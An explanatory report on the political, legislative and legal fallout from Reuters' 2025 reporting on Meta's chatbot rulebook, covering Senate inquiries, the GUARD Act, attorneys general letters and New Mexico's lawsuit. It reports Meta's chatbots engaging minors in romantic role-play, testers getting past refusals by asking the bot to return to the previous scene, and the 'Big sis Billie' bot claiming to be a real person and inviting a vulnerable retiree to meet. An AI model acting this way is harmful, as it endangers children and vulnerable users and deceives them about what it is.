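# Political and regulatory fallout from Jeff Horwitz's 2025 reporting on Meta's chatbots

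## What Reuters reported about Meta's chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal rulebook at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rulebook, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, defined what Meta's chatbots could output and allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks the Senate had opened an investigation, 44 attorneys general had warned the AI industry, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies to hand over information. Meta also restricted what its chatbots may do with teenagers.

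The reporter was Jeff Horwitz, who covers technology for Reuters from San Francisco and previously worked for the Wall Street Journal. He and Engen Tham, a colleague based in Shanghai, won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for their coverage of Meta. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the six winning articles, of which only two deal with chatbots and four with fraudulent advertising.

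### Assistant, characters and companions

The rulebook covered both kinds of chatbot that Meta offers, the Meta AI assistant and AI characters. Meta AI is a general-purpose assistant open to anyone aged 13 or over. It appears in the search bar of Meta's apps and can speak in several voices, some of which Meta licensed from actors, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). AI characters run on the same technology, but each has a persona with its own profile picture, interests and back story. Users make most of the characters with a Meta tool called AI Studio. Meta has made others, including "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach", according to Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, a product rating for parents.

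"AI companion" is a loose term for any chatbot that simulates friendship, romance or emotional support, though laws and bills define it more narrowly and in different ways. A companion does not have to be an AI character. Wall Street Journal testers also got the plain Meta AI assistant to engage in romantic role-play, so a restriction that applies only to AI characters does not address the whole problem.

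### What was already public

The press had covered sexualised chatbots on Meta's platforms before August 2025. In February, the business magazine Fast Company reported on suggestive bots in AI Studio, some designed to seem underage, according to *How Dr. Strange entered my DMs*, an article in the student newspaper The Scribe. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* describes the same finding, saying Instagram's bots could become "hyper-sexual when appearing as children".

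The Wall Street Journal article, which Horwitz wrote before moving to Reuters, came out on 26 April and went much further. The newspaper ran hundreds of test conversations over several months. When the tests began in January, Meta AI took part in sexual scenarios with Instagram accounts registered as belonging to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. The assistant often refused at first or suggested something harmless, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past the refusal by asking it to return to the previous scene. In one test, it used the licensed voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a graphic scenario with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl.

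People who had worked on the bots told the newspaper that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that the team was being too cautious, and that Meta then made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Staff warned that the exception would give minors access to bots that would engage in fantasy sex with children. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards, and the company called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of ordinary use.

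Meta still changed its products, and Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things* (2025) described the change as a response to the Journal's findings. Meta built a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. A few days after the article, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reported that test accounts with birth dates under 18 now got an error page instead of AI Studio. These limits depended on the registered age. In the Journal's last tests before publication, Meta AI still often went along with romantic role-play when a user merely said in the chat that they were underage.

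Officials had reacted to all this in the spring. On 29 April a group of senators wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "appalled", in a letter that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025) published. On 27 May attorneys general's offices from 28 states asked Meta whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual role-play and whether users under 18 could still reach it, and gave the company until 10 June to answer. The letter, on the letterhead of the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025), takes nearly all its facts about the chatbots from Horwitz's article, which it cites repeatedly in its footnotes. By June, lawmakers and prosecutors knew about the bots' behaviour and had an account of Meta's motives that rested largely on unnamed employees, but they did not have the company's written rules.

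### The Content Risk Standards

Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), published on 14 August, described those rules. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined the chatbot behaviour that Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version, and the public knows the original from the passages that Reuters chose to quote or describe.

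The central rule on children allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the examples that followed, a chatbot could describe a child as attractive ("your youthful form is a work of art") and call the body of a shirtless eight-year-old a masterpiece. The sample dialogue for romantic role-play with a minor included a line about leading the child to a bed.

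The document also set limits. It was unacceptable to describe a child under 13 "in terms that indicate they are sexually desirable" or, according to a rule quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, "to describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying". Taken together, the quoted passages allowed a chatbot to lead up to a sexual scene with a minor but not to narrate one. The limit on calling a child desirable, as quoted, covered only children under 13, and 13 is the minimum age for using Meta's assistant. In a letter to Zuckerberg on 8 September, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Meta purports to keep children off its platforms, yet its standards repeatedly worked through hypothetical conversations with them (Markey, 2025).

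In Meta's standards, an "acceptable" output was one that the people training a chatbot should not count as a violation, though it was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document is therefore good evidence of what Meta was prepared to tolerate, but weak evidence of how often any chatbot spoke to a child in this way. The Journal's tests are more relevant to how often this happened, but they were also reporters' probes, not a sample of real teenagers' chats. In a short blog post, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called papers of this kind some of the best documentation there is of how such systems "can be expected to behave", and wished AI companies would publish more of them.

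Beyond its rules on children, the rulebook banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race. Under that exception, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". Meta AI could also produce false content if it added a disclaimer. The rulebook's example was an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, which the document called "verifiably false".

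The document barred Meta AI from giving definitive healthcare advice with wording such as "I recommend". But it allowed a chatbot to tell someone that stage 4 colon cancer is usually treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals, because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The chatbot was to refuse requests for images of a naked Taylor Swift, and for a topless one the document suggested a picture of the singer holding an enormous fish instead. It allowed some violent images, such as a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not an image of him using it on her.

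Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, particularly the race passage. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and a company whose own product generates it. "Legally we don't have the answers yet," she said, but morally, ethically and technically she thought it "clearly a different question". Over the previous decade, most argument about Meta's duties had concerned users' posts. No other user writes a chatbot's replies, and Meta's staff had decided in advance, in the rulebook, which sentences the company's product could produce.

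### Meta's reply

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that the company had removed them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta has clear policies for AI characters that prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. He also said that Meta was still revising the document and had not changed other passages that Reuters had flagged. Rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults were still in force. Meta had no comment on the race and royal-family examples.

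Meta removed the material from its guidelines after Reuters sent questions in early August and before the article appeared. Markey's letter says, slightly inaccurately, that Meta did not revise the guidelines until the Reuters report made them public. The correction hardly helps Meta, since either way a journalist's inquiry prompted the change rather than an internal review.

The word "erroneous" is harder to accept because the passages contained a general rule with several worked examples, rather than one stray example, and the document recorded the approval of three departments. The approvers may not have read those pages of the 200-page document closely, or someone may have added the examples after sign-off. Stone's statement did not explain how the passages got in or how long they had been there. Markey asked Meta to explain how examples are added to the standards and who approves them,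 and requested a copy of the document. Senator Josh Hawley had made similar demands in August when he opened the Senate investigation.

### The retiree and "Big sis Billie"

On the same day, Reuters published a second article by Horwitz, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. His mental focus had never recovered from a stroke in 2017, and he was waiting for a dementia screening. He had begun chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", an AI character that Meta had adapted from an earlier one made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The full transcript is about a thousand words long. The chatbot's messages were flirtatious from the start and proposed meeting in person. When Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied that she was, then gave him a New York street address and a door code.

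On the evening of 25 March 2025 he left home with a suitcase to catch a train to the city, over his family's objections. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allows chatbots to tell users they are real people.

The chat opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. The label "AI" also appeared in small letters under the character's name. However, the profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal an authentic profile. Reuters found nothing in the Content Risk Standards that restricted chatbots from claiming to be human or suggesting real-life meetings. Four months after the death, Horwitz's test chats with Billie still produced invitations to meet in person, including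 one to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

An August letter from Senator Schatz's office (2025) also cites this story by title, though one of its questions is how long users *under 18* should spend with Meta's chatbots. Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX Center had worried about such a focus on minors. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), he noted that the victim was an adult and feared that policymakers would concentrate on age checks and leave adults with few safeguards. He doubted that a one-line disclaimer could do much, because a chatbot may go on to contradict it. He also expected liability to be hard to establish when the harm comes from something the user does afterwards, such as travelling to meet the companion. Wongbandue's case fits this description, because the chatbot's invitation explains why he was out that night but the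 injury came from a fall.

### The celebrity chatbots

In late August Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. That employee's bots, which included other personas, had logged more than 10 million interactions in total, according to KSL's copy of the article, *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. One user-made bot imitated a 16-year-old actor and produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him on request. Stone said that Meta's tools should not have created intimate images of the adults or any images of child celebrities, and he blamed enforcement failures for the pictures of celebrities in lingerie. He described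 the employee's bots as product testing. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before publication.

No senator, attorney general or agency seems to have sent a letter or opened an inquiry specifically in response to this story. Markey's letter of 8 September cites the rulebook article and does not mention the celebrity bots. The story also raised different legal questions. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots fell within the exceptions to California's right of publicity, which bars the commercial use of a person's name or likeness without consent, but the celebrities themselves would have to bring that claim. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal law against AI replicas of voices and likenesses. A bill for one had been reintroduced in April 2025, four months before the article, as Senator Amy Klobuchar's office announced in *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn,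 and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

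## The Senate investigation and the bills in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He criticised Meta publicly on the day the rulebook article appeared and opened an investigation the next morning. In a letter to Zuckerberg dated 15 August 2025, Hawley (2025) said the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products exposed children to "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms" and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He also asked who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done since.

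The question of whether Meta misled regulators may be more dangerous for the company than the chatbot rules themselves. It is unclear whether a rule tolerating flirtation with a child breaks any statute, but giving a regulator assurances that contradict a company's own rules is a more familiar legal problem.

Hawley demanded five groups of documents by 19 September:

- every draft and final version of the Content Risk Standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after them
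- a list of the products the standards governed, with enforcement manuals, known exceptions and controls for minors, including what Meta does when it does not know a user's age
- safety reviews, incident logs and briefings for senior leaders that touched on minors, romantic role-play, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation
- drafts and talking points for Meta's statements about minors' safety and medical advice to users, advertisers, app stores, the FTC and Congress
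- records of who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why

The references to in-person meetings and medical advice show that Hawley's staff had read beyond the passages on children. Hawley also told Meta to preserve all relevant records, including those on personal devices that employees used for work. But a chairman's letter is a request, and only a subpoena would have compelled Meta to comply.

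The press release from Senator Hawley's office, *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025), used stronger language than the letter. It announced an investigation into Meta for "Training its AI Chatbots to Target Children". Nothing Reuters quoted from the rulebook supports the word "target", since the rules covered conversations with children but did not tell anyone to seek them out. "Training" is more accurate, because Meta did use the standards to train its chatbots.

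Hawley's letter is closer to the reporting and refers to rules that "would allow" such exchanges, but it contains a smaller error. Hawley wrote that a chatbot could call an eight-year-old's body "a work of art" of which every inch is a masterpiece. This combines two of the rulebook's examples, and only the "masterpiece" line concerned the eight-year-old.

### What other senators asked for

Four days later Hawley also signed a letter led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. Its ten signers, eight Democrats and two Republicans, put eleven questions to Zuckerberg and asked for answers by 1 September. Hawley had asked for evidence of past decisions in his own letter, but the group mostly wanted Meta to promise to keep its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children, make its AI labels more visible, stop targeted advertising to under-18s and spend more on research into children's development.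 The senators also asked how safety work related to "time to market" and what Meta had changed in its rules, since they could not tell whether the revisions covered violent and false content.

According to Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, a spokesperson told the press that Meta had removed "erroneous" notes added to the underlying policy document. That wording is consistent with notes added after the document was approved, but in the reported reply the spokesperson did not explain who added them or when.

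Edward Markey went further than either group. In his letter of 8 September, he asked Meta to bar everyone under 18 from its chatbots until it could show that they did not endanger children's privacy and safety. He had made the same request in September 2023, when he warned Zuckerberg against "rushing out a product prematurely", and the Reuters reporting gave him new evidence for it. He asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation in which a user claimed to be under 13, and whether the employees who attack Meta's products to find weaknesses worked with the standards. He also pressed Meta to stop training its chatbots on young users' conversations, a practice the company had confirmed to him in 2023. He set a deadline of 29 September. Meta later paused teenagers' access to AI characters, part of what he had asked for.

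Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, used the story to call for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she had long championed. It would give social media companies a "duty of care" towards minors, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it then stalled in the House, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Its drafters had social media feeds in mind, so it was at best an indirect answer to harmful text generated by a company's own chatbot.

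Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who also signed the Schatz letter, called Meta's policies "deeply disturbing and wrong". In his view, the output of generative chatbots should fall outside Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230, passed in 1996, generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. It has protected companies like Meta from lawsuits over harmful content for decades, as Nolan (2025) described in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*.

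Wyden wrote the provision with Chris Cox, then a Republican congressman. Two years before the Reuters article, Wyden and Cox (2023) argued that the law does not protect a company that helps to create content, "even in part", and that generative AI produces content. Wyden later repeated the argument to Gizmodo when users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were generating sexualised images of other people.

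The argument suits the Meta case because employees had written down in advance what the chatbots could output. A company might answer that the real author is the user, who wrote the prompts or the AI Studio persona. That answer would not help much under Wyden and Cox's reading, because a company that shares authorship still counts as an author. But a letter or statement from Wyden does not bind judges, who may read the statute differently from the people who drafted it.

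### The hearing and the wider inquiry

The Meta document was no longer the main focus when the subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September. Three parents testified about what had happened to their children, and none of the cases involved a Meta chatbot. One parent, under the name Jane Doe, said her son had downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI personas, which the app store rated as suitable from age 12. According to *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, within months he had panic attacks, stopped eating and lost 20 pounds, and one day he cut his arm open in front of her and his siblings. The other two were the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, and the father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT.

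Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify. Hawley renewed the invitation after hearing the parents and closed by arguing that AI companies would not change until families could take them before a jury.

Two days after the hearing, Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, due on 17 October. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, includes the letter, in which he wrote that the parents' testimony had "expanded the investigation's scope". Hawley (2025) attached an annex of 14 requests to Meta's copy. He asked for safety tests, any studies of children that the company had suppressed, design features meant to keep users engaged, and every instance in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to block self-harm or sexual interactions with minors. He also asked how long under-18s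 spent on the product, with the hours between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. counted separately, and how often someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within the hour.

These are good questions for an inquiry into chatbots in general, but the annex never mentions the Content Risk Standards, and some of it fits Meta poorly, such as a request for the number of users on each "plan type". The August demand for the rulebook still stood, but the investigation had widened from one company's written rules to how chatbots across the industry affect children.

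Hawley's public claims also became more certain before he had the evidence to support them. In August he asked whether Meta had misled the public. By 17 September, two days before Meta's documents were due, his office was telling the press that he had probed how Meta and other companies "have been misleading Congress and parents". The September letter also states that more than seventy percent of American children "are now using AI chatbots". That figure probably comes from a Common Sense Media survey, which Markey had cited more carefully, saying that 72 percent of *teens* had used an AI companion *at least once*.

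Meta missed the 19 September deadline. Later that month, the company told Business Insider that a technical issue had caused the delay, and that it had since delivered a first batch of documents and would hand over more. The contents of that batch are not public. The subcommittee does not appear to have issued a subpoena to Meta or published any findings by December 2026, so Hawley's two original questions have no official answer. The internal Meta messages about chatbots and minors that have become public came from New Mexico's lawsuit against the company.

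Hawley has since turned to other AI companies. In September 2026 he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about a testing incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

### The GUARD Act

The investigation's clearest product so far is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced with four other senators on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. Hawley later replaced the entire text, and the Judiciary Committee approved the new version 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026.

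The main provision of the U.S. Senate's revised *GUARD Act* (2026) would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. A chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and either shows persistent affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. "Big sis Billie" would almost certainly qualify. The Meta AI assistant is a less clear case, but it might also qualify because the definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, and Meta AI drifted into romantic role-play in the Wall Street Journal's tests.

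To enforce the ban, companies would have to verify that every companion user is an adult. They could use an identity document, age information that a bank or app store derived from one, or another commercially reasonable method. A typed-in birth date alone would not be enough, which matters for Meta because its first restrictions in 2025 depended on the age a user had registered. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze all existing companion accounts until their owners passed the check, and then repeat the check periodically.

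Some rules would protect adults too. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and could not claim to be human or a licensed professional such as a therapist. The ban on claiming to be human would have covered Billie's assurances to Thongbue Wongbandue that she was real. The opening disclosure would have made less difference, since his chat already began with a notice that soon scrolled out of sight. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would have required a reminder every 30 minutes, but the revised version dropped it.

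The bill would also create two federal crimes. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second is offering a chatbot that induces minors to attempt suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Each crime would carry a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term. Companies that break the rules on age checks, disclosure or minors' access would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could sue for court orders to stop violations, and states could keep any law at least as protective as the federal one.

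Much of what the rulebook permitted would probably fall outside the criminal provisions. Federal law defines "sexually explicit conduct" as a list of sexual acts and the lascivious display of genitals. Meta's rules forbade describing sexual acts to a child, but they allowed a chatbot to tell a child that their body is a work of art, which doesn't meet that definition. The ban on companions is more likely to cover the "romantic or sensual" conversations that started the investigation, provided that the chatbot counts as a companion.

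The GUARD Act rests at least as much on the parents' testimony as on Meta's rulebook. Its findings name no company and list the dangers as grooming, addiction, self-harm and harm to others. Nothing that Reuters quoted from the rulebook allowed a chatbot to encourage suicide, so the bill's offence on self-harm must have come from elsewhere, and the parents' accounts are the obvious source. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to a press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), which does not mention Meta.

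The reporting still contributed to the bill. The Meta document prompted the investigation, which led to the hearing where the parents spoke. Five of the ten senators who signed the Schatz letter also later backed the bill, Hawley as sponsor and four others among the 19 cosponsors named in the version reported to the full Senate in May 2026. But the Setzer and Raine families had already sued Character.AI and OpenAI, and Congress might well have heard from them without the Reuters article.

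### Objections to the bill

Civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill would reach far beyond companion chatbots. Its definition of a chatbot covers almost any system whose answers are not fully predetermined, and critics told lawmakers that children could lose access to homework help or customer service bots, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, predicted that companies facing steep fines "won't parse small distinctions" and would simply block minors.

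Some of this criticism applies more to the bill as introduced than to the version the committee approved. The original bill required age checks for all chatbots, and Hawley's revision limited them to companion chatbots. The revision also narrowed the sexual content offence, which had originally covered a chatbot that merely "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. The Record's figure of $100,000 for fines also comes from the original bill. The Record overstates the duty to re-verify ages "periodically" when it says users would have to prove their age every time they talk to a companion.

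Hawley's substitute did not address two other objections. The EFF had criticized the original bill for not letting parents consent to their child's use of a companion and for giving users wrongly classed as minors no right of appeal. In a later post on the revised text, the EFF acknowledged that Congress had narrowed the bill but argued that it combined vague definitions with much heavier penalties. As an example, the EFF said that a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child could still face age checks tied to sensitive personal or financial information.

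The sponsors reply that chatbots have drawn minors into sexual exchanges and encouraged some to kill themselves. That is a strong argument for doing something about companion chatbots, but it does not show that adults should have to produce identification to use them. The revised text partly addresses the privacy concern by limiting what data companies may collect, how long they may keep it and with whom they may share it. Parental consent is harder to settle by redrafting, because the sponsors want children kept away from these products even if their parents approve.

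### Rival bills and the position in December 2026

Other lawmakers preferred to leave more to parents. On 23 June 2026, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework for chatbot safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or "engaging in romantic interactions with children", according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Of all these bills, theirs most directly addresses the kind of conversation that Meta's rulebook allowed.

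Meanwhile, the House and Senate disagreed over a larger set of child-safety bills, mostly about social media. The House passed its package by a wide margin on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A week earlier, Blumenthal had called the House's version of the Kids Online Safety Act "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The main dispute was over the duty of care, which the House had left out of its version.

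In early August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival package that included a duty of care. The package would also make AI companies adopt privacy safeguards for children and offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the duty of care would give federal officials a say over what children can read. The Senate had passed a similar version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, so the House was the obstacle.

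Congress made little progress in the autumn. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Hawley and Blumenthal were by then pressing for a vote on a different AI bill, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In October the House and Senate had still not agreed on the child-safety packages, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). By mid-November senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence policy bill, Mollenkamp (2026) wrote in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members often use it to pass legislation that cannot get through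 alone.

As of early December 2026, the GUARD Act has been on the Senate calendar since 11 May, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a House companion bill the week of the committee vote (Moore, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

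## What state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission did

State attorneys general can sue companies under existing consumer protection laws, so they did not have to wait for Congress. On 25 August 2025, eleven days after Reuters described Meta's rulebook, 44 of them sent a joint warning to the AI industry. Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina led the group with Democrats Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The signers came from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands.

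### The warning to the industry

Accounts of the letter differ on how many companies received it. The text published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) has 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. Replika is a companion app made by Luka, so the list covers 12 companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) lists all 13 names. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) omits Character Technologies. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* puts the number at 11, omitting Microsoft and Nomi AI.

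The attorneys general wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" and that Meta's internal documents approved of assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Their letter is a poor guide to the rulebook's contents. The phrase about roleplay matches Reuters' description of the passages Meta removed, not the rulebook's own wording, and the rulebook's example of an eight-year-old did not involve role-play. In a footnote, the attorneys general also wrote that Meta let its assistants produce false and demeaning content "for children", although Reuters had described those rules as general. These inaccuracies do not excuse Meta, whose actual rule on "romantic or sensual" conversations applied to "a child" with no lower age limit.

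The attorneys general argued mainly that conduct that would be illegal for a person "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". They added that the assistants' behaviour appeared to break their states' criminal laws, but cited no statute. A prosecutor would probably struggle to apply such laws to a chatbot, since most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The case would have to rest on what people at the company knew or intended, which the rulebook would help to show. Skrmetti made this point in his press release, contrasting an algorithm that goes astray with managers who "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming". "Grooming" is his word for what the rulebook allowed.

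The attorneys general also wrote in the letter that companies that profit from children's engagement have a legal obligation to them as consumers. This argument is less dramatic than the letter's others but may be more useful in practice, because state consumer protection laws often let an attorney general seek a penalty for each violation. New Mexico later won a large verdict against Meta under such a law.

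The attorneys general warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." A company that has received such a warning will find it harder to plead ignorance later. But the letter was not binding, and the attorneys general asked no questions and set no deadline, whereas Hawley had already demanded documents from Meta by a fixed date. They also proposed no specific enforcement action, as the National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged in its press release. Replika told 404 Media that it shared their commitment to protecting children and had designed its product only for adults.

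Reuters' reporting clearly prompted the letter, which discusses Meta's rules in its third paragraph. But the attorneys general also cited the letter many of them had sent Meta in May after Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article, as well as lawsuits over chatbots from Google and Character.AI. In one suit, a family alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had suggested to a teenager that he kill his parents.

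Texas did not sign, but its attorney general, Ken Paxton, had announced his own investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI a week earlier, on 18 August. He wanted to know whether the companies had misled users, including children, by presenting chatbots as mental health tools, and he issued civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce information. The timing suggests a reaction to Reuters, but the subject is closer to an April 404 Media story about user-made chatbots on Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists.

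In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies again, this time about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Unlike the August letter, this one included requests for concrete measures, such as independent audits.

### New Mexico obtains Meta's messages

The most revealing evidence came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta on 5 December 2023, 20 months before the Reuters articles. Torrez, who also signed the August letter, accused the company of exposing young users to child sexual abuse material and letting adults solicit explicit images from them, Fortune (2024) reported. The internal messages he relied on at the time were from 2020 and 2021 and concerned matters such as adult strangers contacting children on Instagram.

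Torrez asked for Meta's chatbot records late in the case. In a filing on 10 October 2025, Meta argued that chatbots were outside the scope of the lawsuit and that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" four months before trial. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The timing makes it plausible that the August articles prompted his request, though he does not seem to have said so publicly.

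Some of what he obtained became public on 26 January 2026, and Horwitz described it in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Some messages are about adults who wanted romantic exchanges with chatbots playing characters under 18. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think creating and marketing such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them. According to a February 2024 message, he believed adults should not be able to use "U18 AIs for romance purposes".

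The messages about real teenagers are more damaging to him. According to the same February message, from an employee whose name the filing redacts, he wanted to block "explicit" conversations with *at least younger* teens. That left open what older teenagers could do and did not rule out romance short of explicit sex. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to frame its approach around "choice and non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

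In March 2024 two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One said colleagues had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the technology off, but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers used the companions for, and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

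These messages are employees' accounts, sometimes second-hand, of what Zuckerberg thought or decided. He wrote none of them, and New Mexico chose which ones to file. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even this selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. In an X post reproduced by Benzinga, he added that the documents contradicted Reuters' headline.

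Stone has a point about explicit content, since the messages show Zuckerberg wanted to limit it, but his case on parental controls is weaker. Meta did not deny that Zuckerberg had rejected them, either in the replies Reuters quoted or in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. A company representative instead pointed Engadget to the controls Meta had announced in October 2025.

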